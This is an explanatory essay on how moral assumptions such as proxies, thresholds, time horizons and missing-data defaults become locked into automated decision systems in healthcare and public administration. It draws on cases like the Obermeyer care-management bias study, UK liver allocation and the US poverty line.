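# How moral assumptions become fixed in automated systems in healthcare and other institutions, and how they can be challenged and changed

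## What it means for a moral assumption to be built into a system and locked in

Hospitals, insurers and public agencies use software to make many routine decisions, such as how to rank patients for extra care, how much to pay in benefits and which tax returns to inspect. These programs rest on judgements about what matters, who counts and which harm is worse. Once other work depends on a program, those judgements can be hard to change, even for the people formally in charge of it. Research on this problem comes from public administration, legal theory, medicine and, more recently, the study of artificial intelligence.

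### The basic terms

A hypothetical clinic runs a support programme for people with long-term illness, in which a nurse phones them every week, sorts out their prescriptions and arranges transport. Software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the clinic offers the programme to everyone who scores above 60. A woman with diabetes scores 57. She has missed most of her appointments since her husband died, and the receptionist, who is sure she needs the programme, asks why the cutoff is 60. Nobody on the staff knows who chose it or why. The practice manager believes the software supplier did, and the supplier's helpdesk believes the clinic did.

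The number is a threshold, the score at which a system switches from one decision to another. If the clinic lowered it, more places would go to people who could have managed without one, and if the clinic raised it, more people who need help would be missed. The clinic cannot determine by measurement how many wasted places are worth one missed patient. Suppose also that the score counts last year's visits to the clinic as a proxy for need, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for what the clinic cares about. A woman who has stopped coming would then appear healthy to the clinic even if she still needed help.

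The threshold and the proxy each contain a **moral assumption**, which is a judgement about what matters, who counts or which harm is worse. The system's output depends on that judgement whether or not anyone stated it. Quite possibly nobody did, since the threshold of sixty may have been the default in a test version.

After some years, the manager hires nurses for the number of patients above 60, an insurer pays the clinic per enrolled patient, and a regional health office compares clinics by enrolment. The scoring software has become **automated infrastructure**, meaning software, formulas and data standards that are used in many decisions and that other systems and rules rely on. Each new dependence makes the cutoff of 60 harder to change. This process is called **entrenchment**, and its causes vary a good deal from case to case. It can end in **lock-in**, where the assumption stays in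 force because changing it is too hard, not because those responsible would choose it again.

Some definitions of lock-in consider only how hard it is to change course. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. (Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on early events that could easily have gone differently, such as the choice of a default in a test version.) That definition is enough for long-lived, expensive equipment, but for a moral assumption it also matters whether people want to change it. A hospital might find it prohibitively expensive to stop treating the sickest patients first, but the rule does not lock the hospital in as long as staff and patients would still choose it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the phrase "value lock-in" much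 more broadly, for harmful or outdated values that persist across a whole society.

The receptionist can **contest** the decision about this woman, or the rule behind it, by challenging it before someone who has the power to change it. A complaint to the helpdesk does not count, because the helpdesk has no such power. If she wins, someone still has to **revise** the assumption, which means changing it in the running system and repairing its effects on past cases where the clinic can. A phone call that gets one woman onto the programme does not revise the assumption, because the threshold stays at 60.

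### How discretion moved from officials to designers

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch public administration scholars Bovens and Zouridis described how an institution gets into the clinic's position. They followed student grants and traffic fines, two large government operations, through several decades of computerisation. They started with the "street-level bureaucrat", Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion, or freedom to depart from the usual result in a particular case.

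The officials who awarded student grants once had a great deal of discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could decide that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford his own education. These moral assumptions were crude, but each was held by a particular person with whom a student could at least argue.

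Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. They then spread backwards through the work, because automating one step forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. A printed template needs fixed categories. Fixed categories call for a standard assessment, and a standard assessment determines in advance which facts anyone will collect. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A new law in 1986 laid down the assessment in elaborate detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officers. After that a student's case reached a living person for assessment only if the student lodged a formal objection. Following another reorganisation around 1996, students increasingly entered their own data and the staff turned to building and linking systems. Bovens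 and Zouridis gave the stages names:

| Stage | Role of the computer | Human part in individual cases | Backbone of the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level bureaucracy | Supportive | Full | Case managers |
| Screen-level bureaucracy | Leading | Partial | Production managers |
| System-level bureaucracy | Decisive | None | Systems designers |

Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor and then a judge could weigh the circumstances. Afterwards cameras recorded the offence and a central agency's computers sent out a fixed fine. Under the old system, a prosecutor might have reduced the fine if the driver could prove that a road sign had been missing. Under the new one, the law did not allow a reduction and the agency had no means of giving one.

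System designers, legal policy staff and IT experts still exercised discretion. They decided which definition to use, what a vague term in the statute meant and which databases to connect, and those decisions then applied to every case. In one instance, they turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm based on a particular reading of the law, and an administrative court rejected that reading.

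Bovens and Zouridis thought automation had brought real gains, because an official's prejudices could no longer affect a grant and an expert system would not check whether an applicant had come by car. They cited research by Groothuis and Svensson, from 2000, in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems supported them fully. According to a footnote, most of the errors arose where the system gave incomplete support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. The half-automated office may therefore be the worst of the three. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) similarly warns that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control if the human only quickly endorses an option the machine has generated, much as Dutch grants officers did in the early 1980s.

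Bovens and Zouridis feared that automated systems could be arbitrary in hard cases, through rigidity rather than the partiality that officials had shown. Facts that matter to justice in one person's case get lost when designers turn policy into code, a problem they called "digital rigidity". Their remedies included hardship clauses, which would let citizens point to circumstances that the algorithm did not account for.

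Eighteen years later, in the same line of research, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) found in *Automated Discretion* that computers made 77% of Dutch child-benefit decisions in 2014 and settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns citizens submitted each year. In both systems the content of the decision rules was "virtually untraceable". Engineers had been adding to old applications for years, so even IT experts could not separate the rules from the surrounding process. This resembles the clinic's forgotten 60, but on a national scale. Decisions were also hard to reverse fully. When an agency withdrew a decision already recorded as a code in the data, it could not always delete the code, and the only technical option was to attach a note that the entry was wrong.

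Discretion does not always shift to designers as neatly as the three stages suggest. Zouridis and colleagues also review studies in which inspectors worked around their software to keep some leeway, and one in which discretion remained at the operational level but was hidden. Ministers and senior managers also keep formal authority over what engineers propose. The claim that discretion has passed to designers is about who makes the choices in practice, while the law may give that power to others.

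The account in the 2002 article probably fits the administrative side of healthcare best. The article covers agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and it leaves open whether nursing or teaching would go the same way. It also notes that a law with an if/then structure is far easier to automate than one that lists interests for an official to weigh. Much bedside work involves that kind of weighing. But an insurer's prior authorization, the requirement that a doctor get approval before giving a treatment, looks much like the student grants office, and so does the clinic's cut-off.

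### The case for fixed rules

The case of the girl who got a smaller grant because she could sew is a good argument for fixed rules. Under such rules, people in the same situation get the same result, applicants can work out beforehand what to expect, and officials cannot favour their friends.

American criminal sentencing gives some idea of how much discretion reduces equal treatment. *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, by the commentator michaelgheller, cites a finding by the researcher Yang that when sentencing guidelines bound judges, a defendant who drew a relatively harsh judge received 2.8 months more than he would have from an average one. After the guidelines became advisory in 2005, that gap doubled. The estimate is second-hand but still hard to dismiss. It measures how far judges differ from one another, not whether their sentences are right, since a uniform sentence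 can be uniformly too long.

Rules also give the wrong result in some cases, which Schauer (1991) illustrates in *Rules and the Rule of Law* with a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to ensure that drivers are responsible, but it excludes some fifteen-year-olds who would drive responsibly and allows some adults who do not. An official who treats the age limit as a rule of thumb considers its purpose and lets a careful fifteen-year-old drive. An official who treats it as a rule applies it anyway, knowing that the result is wrong by the rule's own purpose. Schauer holds that this second attitude is what makes something a rule, though he adds that real decision-making lies on a continuum between the two.

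Schauer calls a generalisation "entrenched" when officials may not make exceptions to it in individual cases. Entrenchment as defined earlier is instead about how hard it is for anyone to change the rule itself over time. A rule can be entrenched in one sense but not the other. No police officer may make an exception to the driving age, but a legislature could change it next year with one vote. A guideline that doctors are free to ignore in any given case may stay in the textbooks for decades.

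A rule can therefore be rigid in each case and still be easy to change over the years. In *Problems with Rules*, Sunstein (1995) went further and defended "legitimate rule revision", in which officials and citizens may soften a rule's hard edges.

Schauer considers the usual arguments from certainty and predictability "frequently overstated" and defends rules largely as a way of allocating power. That defence supports automated systems less than it may seem to. If a minimum driving age is valuable because it leaves the choice to the legislature rather than the roadside officer, then a threshold typed in by a supplier's engineer lacks that value, because the engineer had no authority to settle the question and may not have known he was settling it.

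Even so, the clinic's score should be compared with what the staff did before they had it, which may have been to offer places to the patients who asked most insistently. *The social consequences of AI delegation* argues more generally that AI advice can improve poor decisions and reach people who have no professional to ask, so any verdict depends on the baseline and on which people are being considered.

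### Telling stability from lock-in

An assumption's age is therefore not evidence against it. Three questions help to show whether an assumption has lasted because people endorse it or because they are stuck with it.

Some built-in assumptions were chosen more openly than others. The flat Dutch speeding fine followed from a change in the law. Politicians approved the amended regulations and IT budgets for the wider shift to automated administration, but Bovens and Zouridis report that there was never an explicit debate on whether the change was desirable. The clinic's 60 was chosen even less openly. That does not make it wrong, and 60 may turn out to be a sensible number. But nobody has recorded the reasons for it, so when circumstances change there is no way to check whether those reasons still hold.

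**Can the people it affects challenge it?** The woman who scored 57 probably does not know she has a score. A formal right of appeal may not be enough, since an official who can reopen one case often has no power to change the rule behind the decision. Small practical barriers also matter. The Dutch fine notices, for example, at first omitted the collection agency's telephone number. Years without complaints suggest approval only if people knew what to complain about and had somewhere to complain.

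**Would those responsible choose it again today?** This question comes closest to the definition of lock-in, but it is the hardest to answer because nobody is currently making the choice, and managers tend to defend what they run. Better evidence comes from moments when the choice is open, such as when the clinic buys new software and either discusses the threshold and settles on 60 again or copies the old number because the insurer expects it in reports. Even sincere endorsement may be the product of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs shape the data or opinions from which it, or its successor, later learns. Nurses who have only met patients above the threshold may come to believe that those are the patients who need the programme. The people in charge may also be content with an assumption whose burdens fall on somebody else, so their endorsement is no substitute for a way to challenge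 it.

The answers can differ. If the clinic's managers would not choose 60 again and could change it in an afternoon, the problem is neglect. If they would not choose it again but cannot afford to redo the staffing, the insurer's contract and the regional statistics, the assumption is locked in. An assumption that nobody chose or could contest, but that everyone approves of once they see it, is not locked in under the definition above, though that approval is a matter of luck.

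Anyone who wants to challenge a suspect assumption first has to find it, which the clinic's staff had not managed to do even with the number on the screen in front of them. Next they have to judge how hard it will be to change, since that determines whom to approach and with what. They can then challenge a single decision or the rule behind it. If the challenge succeeds, the assumption has to be replaced while other people still depend on the system. Whoever designs the next system can make all of these steps easier for the people who come later.

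## Finding the moral assumptions in a running system

Moral assumptions tend to appear in the same few parts of most scoring systems, so a reviewer can check those parts in a fixed order. The reviewer starts with the quantity the software predicts, because a mistake there distorts everything later, and then checks the categories, the time horizon, the threshold and the default for missing data.

*Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) distinguishes explicit methods, in which designers write values into a formula or a set of logical rules, from implicit ones, in which a system picks up patterns from data. Anyone who obtains the formula or rules can read the explicit values, but implicit values usually come to light only when someone compares the system's results with what happened to the people involved. Tzeng and Dignum also note that different values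 can lead to the same behaviour. A clinic that turns away most applicants may be saving money, or its managers may believe that most people cope better alone. The list of refusals would look the same in either case, so a search for moral assumptions needs documents as well as tests.

| Place | Question to ask | Document | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity predicted | What exactly does the score forecast, and is that what the institution cares about? | Model specification, under "label", "target" or "outcome" | Compare people with equal scores on a direct measure of what matters |
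| Categories | Which groups get different treatment, and who fits none of them? | List of codes, eligibility policy | Change one category on a test record and run it again |
| Time horizon | When does the counting of benefits and harms start and stop? | Model specification, evaluation plan | Recalculate old cases with a longer period and see who moves |
| Threshold | How many false alarms is one missed case worth? | Settings file, contract, minutes | Check how many people scoring near the cutoff turned out to need help |
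| Missing data | What happens when a field is empty? | Data dictionary, technical manual | Blank out a field on complete records and run them again |

The supplier often holds these documents. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system they use, recording its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A hospital could ask for the same information before it signs a contract. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can still run several of the tests on its own records.

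### The quantity predicted

A model's label is the quantity it is trained to predict, which may differ from what the product's name suggests. Hospital databases have no column for need, so a developer who wants to sell a measure of need has to train the model to predict something else.

In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed how much that substitution matters. They studied commercial software that American health systems used to pick patients for care management, a programme much like the clinic's, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. According to SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study, *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, the software reached 70 million patients a year.

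Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the insurance claims used to calculate the scores and medical records showing how ill each patient turned out to be. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score, who should have been about equally ill if the score measured need.

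At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The manufacturer had left race out of the inputs. The problem came from the label, total medical spending in the coming year. The software predicted spending well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of their spending understated how ill they were. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted spending accurately would have passed it.

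To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a list without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which nobody knows when making a forecast, so the increase shows the size of the gap and not what a better product would achieve.

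Another experiment comes closer to that. The team trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. For each one they looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
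| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, but the selected patients then accounted for less of the hospital's spending. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the programme's purpose. The manufacturer had sensible reasons for choosing costs. The programme was partly meant to cut them, insurers already had the spending data, and the Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. A health label still leaves some assumptions in place. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the programme, which may not be true.

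Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. The researchers would have expected 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and the difference is well within chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A trial label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and the manufacturer began working on a better version.

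These figures describe one product as it was more than ten years ago, so they are better evidence of how a label can go wrong than of what the product does today. Later commentary has focused more on causes. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, attribute the lower spending to systemic racism that kept Black patients from treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues had listed several possible causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but could not separate them with their data. A hospital can change the label without knowing which causes are responsible, but changing it does not remove the barriers to care.

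### The categories

A computer needs fixed categories, as the Dutch grants office discovered when it began printing letters from templates. Each category determines which people the system treats alike, and some also come with different moral standards.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), the UK's policy on who may join the waiting list for a liver, openly sets different standards for adults and some children. It selects adults largely by expected outcomes. For some children, it accepts a smaller chance of long-term success because that chance may be well worth having for them and their families. It also gives a practical reason: surgeons can split a liver, which helps many children with little effect on the overall supply. Both reasons seem sound, but whoever set the boundary between child and adult also decided who could qualify for the more generous standard.

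A new category can give people a claim they could not make before. *Liver transplantation for critically ill patients with acute on chronic liver failure* (Masson, 2024) describes a national UK programme that gave waiting-list priority to people whose long-standing liver disease had suddenly worsened and whose other organs were failing. Surgeons had rarely given these patients transplants because they feared that many would die and that the operations would use up scarce resources.

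Other categories are too coarse. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* criticises the usual rules for patients with liver cancer because they can give the same priority to people with very different chances of survival. It recommends a single score for patients with and without cancer.

The simplest test is to change one category in a record and run it through the system again. Kusner and Loftus suggest a version for human decisions, in which researchers send health professionals two patient profiles that are identical except for names associated with different ethnic groups. The test works well for anything the system uses directly, such as the race term that kidney equations used to contain. It would have missed the problem Obermeyer and colleagues found, because race was not an input. An investigator therefore also has to compare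 results across groups that the system does not record.

That comparison also requires choosing how to categorize patients. Obermeyer and colleagues put every patient who identified as Black in one group, whatever other identities the patient reported. This let them study one historically important difference, but they acknowledge that it kept them from studying people with more than one racial or ethnic identity.

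### The time horizon

Before 2018, the UK offered donor livers to transplant centres by geographic zone, and each centre chose among its patients by estimated need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, evaluates the national scheme that replaced this system. The scheme ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses one statistical model to estimate how long a patient would survive on the waiting list and another to estimate how long they would survive after a transplant. The score reflects the difference, which is the extra life the transplant would bring. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the recipient and seven about the donor.

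Critics object that the score counts survival over only a few years, which works against younger patients. Suppose, for example, that it counts five years. A woman of 25 would live for 4 of those years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, so her benefit is 0.8 years. A man of 62 would live for 1.5 years without a transplant and 4.3 with one, so his benefit is 2.8 years and he goes first. If the score counted all the years until death, she might gain thirty years and he might gain nine, so she would go first.

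*Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, on agediscrimination.info, reports that younger patients wait an average of 156 days longer for a liver than patients over 60, on a list of about 700 people. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make tough choices and uses the system to save as many lives as possible.

The reply is partly convincing. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, but death rates also evened out across age groups and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. Still, saving the most lives is a different aim from gaining the most years of life, and the reply contains no reason for stopping the count where it does. It is also unclear how much of the 156-day gap the window causes, since younger patients may wait longer partly because they are less likely to die soon.

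A longer window would not necessarily favour the youngest. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients with and without a transplant, and finds a gain of 4.93 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 for those aged 70 or over. The youngest group gained less than people in their fifties and sixties, partly because they lived longer without a transplant. But the study has its own time horizon, because it uses restricted mean survival time, which counts years only up to a fixed end point. Its estimate of life expectancy after a transplant for people aged 18 to 29, 12.57 years, probably reflects where the counting stopped.

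The date from which survival is measured also matters. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges its scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the national list, rather than from the day of the operation. Counting from the operation would leave out everyone who died waiting.

NHS Blood and Transplant could test the critics' claim by recalculating past offers with a longer window and counting how many livers would have gone to someone else. It might still keep the present window, since longer forecasts are less reliable and a lifetime window would give many older patients low priority because of their age. The choice of window also matters in less dramatic systems. The American software predicted only one year's spending, so an illness that would become expensive in five years hardly affected the score.

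### The threshold

A threshold trades false alarms, which waste places, against missed cases, and a short calculation recovers the rate of exchange.

Let p be the probability that a patient needs the programme. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, or false positive, and c_FN the cost of a missed case, or false negative. These costs include everything that matters about the error, such as wasted money, anxiety and worse health. If the clinic offers the patient a place, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of the error is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it refuses, the expected cost is p × c_FN. The clinic should offer a place whenever refusing has the higher expected cost. The threshold p* is the probability at which the two are equal:

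p* × c_FN = (1 − p*) × c_FP

Moving everything that contains p* to one side gives p* × (c_FP + c_FN) = c_FP, and therefore:

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

An investigator usually knows the threshold and wants the costs, so it helps to turn the formula round:

c_FN / c_FP = (1 − p*) / p*

If the clinic acts at 20%, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, so the clinic is treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. Counting patients shows why. Among 100 people who each have a 20% chance of needing the programme, offering everyone a place produces 80 false alarms, and refusing everyone produces 20 missed cases. A clinic that finds those results equally bad counts one missed case as equal to four false alarms. At a threshold of 50%, a common default in prediction software, the two errors count equally, and at 10% a missed case counts as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

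The clinic's 60 is a score, not a probability, so it can't go straight into the formula. The practice manager would first have to look up past patients who scored close to 60 and find out how many needed help. If one in five did, the ratio is four to one. The manager can then ask the nurses whether they agree with that ratio, which is far easier to answer than whether 60 is the right number.

The same cutoff can imply different ratios for different people. Suppose that, among patients who score 60, 40% of those who have stopped coming to appointments need the programme, compared with 20% of the others, because the score counts visits and so understates the need of people who don't come. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, for those who have stopped coming and 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, for the others. The clinic therefore gives a missed case much less weight when the patient has stopped coming, though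 probably nobody there would defend that. Obermeyer and colleagues found a gap of this kind at the 97th percentile.

The formula also assumes that the clinic has room for everyone above the cutoff. Often a budget sets the cutoff, as it presumably does when a hospital enrols the top 3%. The ratio then shows the relative weight the budget implies for the two errors, and anyone who objects to that weight would need to raise it with whoever sets the budget.

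### The default when data are missing

When a field is empty, a system may reject the record, send it to a person or fill the gap with a zero, an average or an estimate. Each option makes somebody bear the cost of the missing information. If an insurer's software refuses a prior authorization request because the doctor forgot to attach a test result, the patient bears it. If the software approves the request and asks for the result later, the insurer does. (A language model has moral defaults too, which it falls back on when a user leaves something unsaid, though no data dictionary lists them.)

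An investigator can easily test how a system treats missing data by taking complete records, blanking out one field at a time and checking whether the scores rise or fall. The investigator then finds out whose records usually lack that field. They are likely to be people who have recently moved, changed insurer or arrived from abroad. If blanks lower the score and occur mostly in these people's records, the system's default for missing data puts them at a disadvantage.

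Some gaps are harder to see because no field is empty. An insurance database has no entry for treatment that a patient needed but never received, so the total comes out lower. The clinic's count of visits also leaves out care that patients needed but didn't get.

Kusner and Loftus recommend that modellers state their assumptions about anything they could not observe. If a model predicts health need without data on access to care, its makers should set out how access might affect costs and how ethnicity might affect access. Kusner and Loftus also suggest testing how far the results would change under different assumptions, including the worst case. The clinic could assume that everyone who had missed several appointments was seriously ill, and count how many would cross the threshold. If hardly any would, the default probably does little harm, but if dozens would, a nurse should start phoning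 them.

### Whether a choice is purely technical

An engineer could fairly object that most of this is ordinary technical work. Every blood test has a cutoff and every forecast has an end date, and doctors use both without debating values. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, call this kind of view the "ordinary evidence model". On this view, an algorithm's output is medical evidence like any other. Regulators check that it is accurate and effective, and doctors supply the ethics when they decide what to do with it.

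Gundersen and Bærøe reject the model, mainly because doctors cannot answer for choices they had no part in and often cannot see. They also worry that values fixed in a design can take decisions away from patients, who may differ over whether a few more months of life are worth burdensome side effects. The American care-management software adds a practical reason to doubt the model. The software was accurate by its own measure and doctors had the final say on many of the patients, but the enrolled group was still much like the one the scores alone would have produced.

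The objection holds for some choices, though, so an investigator needs a way to tell which. A good test is whether people with different values, given the same facts, would choose differently.

British transplant medicine offers examples of both kinds. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes how the UK developed its own measure of how sick liver patients are, because it predicted their survival on the waiting list more accurately than the American one. That choice was largely technical, since a doctor who wants to treat the sickest first and a doctor who wants to gain the most years of life would both prefer the more accurate measure. The UK also simulated allocation by need, by utility and by benefit, and found that the benefit model reduced deaths on the waiting list and gained the most years of life across the population. The two doctors could accept every figure in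 the simulation and still disagree about which model to use. *Benefit in liver transplantation*, which reports a survey of medical staff, patients and others, describes urgency and benefit as competing principles, since the most urgent patients are often so ill that they do worse after a transplant. There is still no consensus on whether allocation should count benefit at all, according to work on liver cancer patients.

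Even the choice of a fairness measure can depend on a moral judgement that more engineering would not settle. The news organisation ProPublica accused the makers of COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, of racial discrimination. A 2018 paper by Loftus and colleagues, also in Stoyanovich and Wood's reader, explains that the two sides were using different definitions of fairness. ProPublica asked whether the chance of a correct prediction was the same for every race, both among people who reoffended and among those who did not. The company asked whether a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for each race. When the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ, no system can meet both standards except in special cases, such as a score that makes no errors.

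Many choices have both a technical and a moral part. Statisticians can judge how far ahead a survival model forecasts reliably, but how much weight to give the later years is a moral judgment. Separating the two keeps an argument about values from turning into one about statistics, which most patients would lose.

Presenting a decision in technical terms can hide the political choices behind it. Caputo argues that as government work becomes more technical, courts, legislatures and the public find it harder to see a decision's assumptions and trade-offs. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a US Supreme Court case that involved emissions modelling: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Hospital managers who can't follow a supplier's documentation are likely to defer to the supplier in much the same way.

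Whether a number is set by regulation or in software also affects who gets to argue about it. Caputo describes how the US government took three years and processed 700,000 public comments to change one number, the limit for fine particles in the air. He gives this as an example of excessive procedure, and he may well be right. But the clinic's cutoff of 60 also determines who gets protection, and nobody had a chance to comment on it because it was a software setting.

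An investigator can run the test with a few people who have different priorities, such as a nurse, a finance manager and a patient. Each person sees the same table of what would happen at several settings and picks a setting. If they choose differently, the choice of setting involves a moral assumption. If they agree, the choice may be technical, or they may all share the same moral assumption. The group should therefore include someone whom the system turns away at its current setting.

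## What older rule-bound institutions show about rules that outlast their reasons

Institutions followed fixed rules long before they had software, and historians can trace some of those rules through decades of memos and minutes. This section compares the American poverty line, Oregon's ranking of medical treatments, the listing of homosexuality as a mental disorder, and the precedents that courts follow. For each, it describes who chose the rule, what came to depend on it, who tried to change it, and why those attempts succeeded or failed.

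### The American poverty line

The US government counts a family as poor if its cash income before tax is below a threshold that depends on the family's size and composition. Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the Social Security Administration, worked out the thresholds in 1963 and 1964. She needed a line so she could compare how likely different kinds of families with children were to have low incomes, and did not set out to define poverty for the whole country (Fisher 1992, *The Development and History of the Poverty Thresholds*).

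Nobody had an agreed minimum standard for housing, clothing or medical care, but the Department of Agriculture published food plans at four levels of cost. Orshansky took the cheapest, the "economy" plan, which the department meant for temporary or emergency use. A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food. She imagined an average family cutting all its spending by the same proportion until its food bill fell to the cost of the plan. At that point, she assumed, everything else the family bought would also be minimal but adequate. So for these families:

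threshold = cost of the food plan ÷ share of income spent on food

In 1963 the poverty threshold for a nonfarm family of four was $3,130 a year. Because the threshold was set at three times the food budget, this implies about $20 a week for food.

Other reasonable choices would have given a higher line. A second government survey found that families spent a smaller share on food, which would have made the multiplier just over four. Orshansky also calculated thresholds from the next food plan up, giving $4,005 for the same family. According to *Remembering Mollie Orshansky* (2008), she preferred this higher set. But the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency that led President Johnson's War on Poverty, adopted the lower set in May 1965, probably because it counted about as many people as poor as White House economists had in an earlier rough estimate.

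Fisher calls Orshansky's method "normative, not empirical". The one-third figure came from families at every income level, not from a study of how poor families lived. Among families that spent only the cost of the economy plan on food, only about one in ten got a good diet. Orshansky claimed only that her line showed how much income was too little.

The first serious attempt to raise the poverty line came in 1968, when the line was three years old. The Social Security Administration proposed recalculating it from a newer version of the economy food plan, which cost 8% more, and in April a meeting of technical staff from several agencies agreed. The Office of Economic Opportunity and the White House economists then rejected the proposal, although their own representatives had accepted it. By then the Office was using the line to decide who qualified for some of its programmes, and a higher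 line would have disrupted their budgets and regulations. Another obstacle was that the agencies disagreed about how to estimate incomes and adjust for prices. In July the Bureau of the Budget ordered the Census Bureau not to change the thresholds that year.

A committee then reviewed the thresholds and decided to adjust them each year only for changes in consumer prices. It also raised the separate, lower thresholds for farm families. In August 1969 the Bureau of the Budget told all federal executive agencies to use the revised thresholds for statistics, which made Orshansky's measure the official definition of poverty.

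Updating for prices alone keeps the purchasing power of the line constant. It also fixes the multiplier at its 1955 value. Suppose that families become richer and food falls from a third of their spending to a fifth. Orshansky's formula would then divide by a fifth, so the multiplier would rise from 3 to 5. With a food budget of $11,000 a year, the threshold would be $55,000 instead of $33,000, an increase of two-thirds. A family with an income of $40,000 would be poor by the new calculation and not by the old one. (The budget is only an illustration. The official line has followed general prices since 1969, so a third of it no longer equals the cost of a food plan.)

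There is still a good case for the fixed standard. If the line rises whenever typical families spend more, the poverty rate may not fall even when poor families can afford more than before. A line with constant purchasing power would record that improvement. However, *The Development and History of the U.S. Poverty Thresholds* (Fisher, 1997) cites evidence from several countries that people who draw up a new minimum set it higher, after adjusting for inflation, when the population has grown richer. A price index cannot settle the moral question of whether poverty means lacking what people needed in 1963 or what they need now.

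In 1973 a government subcommittee proposed, as a compromise, that officials recalculate the thresholds every ten years with an up-to-date food plan and multiplier, and rework the previous ten years' figures on the new basis so that researchers could still compare them. This would have eased much of the worry about losing a consistent series, but the government made no change. Another review, ordered by Congress, produced a long report and 17 technical papers in 1976 but recommended no specific change.

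Smaller revisions went through more easily. Around 1980 the Census Bureau switched to a different version of the consumer price index, and Fisher reports no known record of any discussion. In 1981 the government stopped using lower thresholds for farm families and for families headed by women, after a Justice Department task force had found the distinction by sex discriminatory. The committee that prepared the 1981 changes had sought revisions that would not appear to change the number of poor people much.

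Max Weber, the German sociologist whose *Economy and Society* was published posthumously in 1922, helps explain why agencies kept using the poverty line. He described bureaucracy as administration by trained officials who work from written rules and files and apply the rules without regard to the person in front of them. A published dollar figure is ideal for such officials because they can apply it identically to everyone. Weber also thought that an established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy, because rulers and citizens alike come to rely on it. The events of 1968 fit that account. But Weber's officials have clearly assigned responsibilities, whereas no agency had the main responsibility for keeping the definition of poverty up to date, even though the Census Bureau published the statistics.

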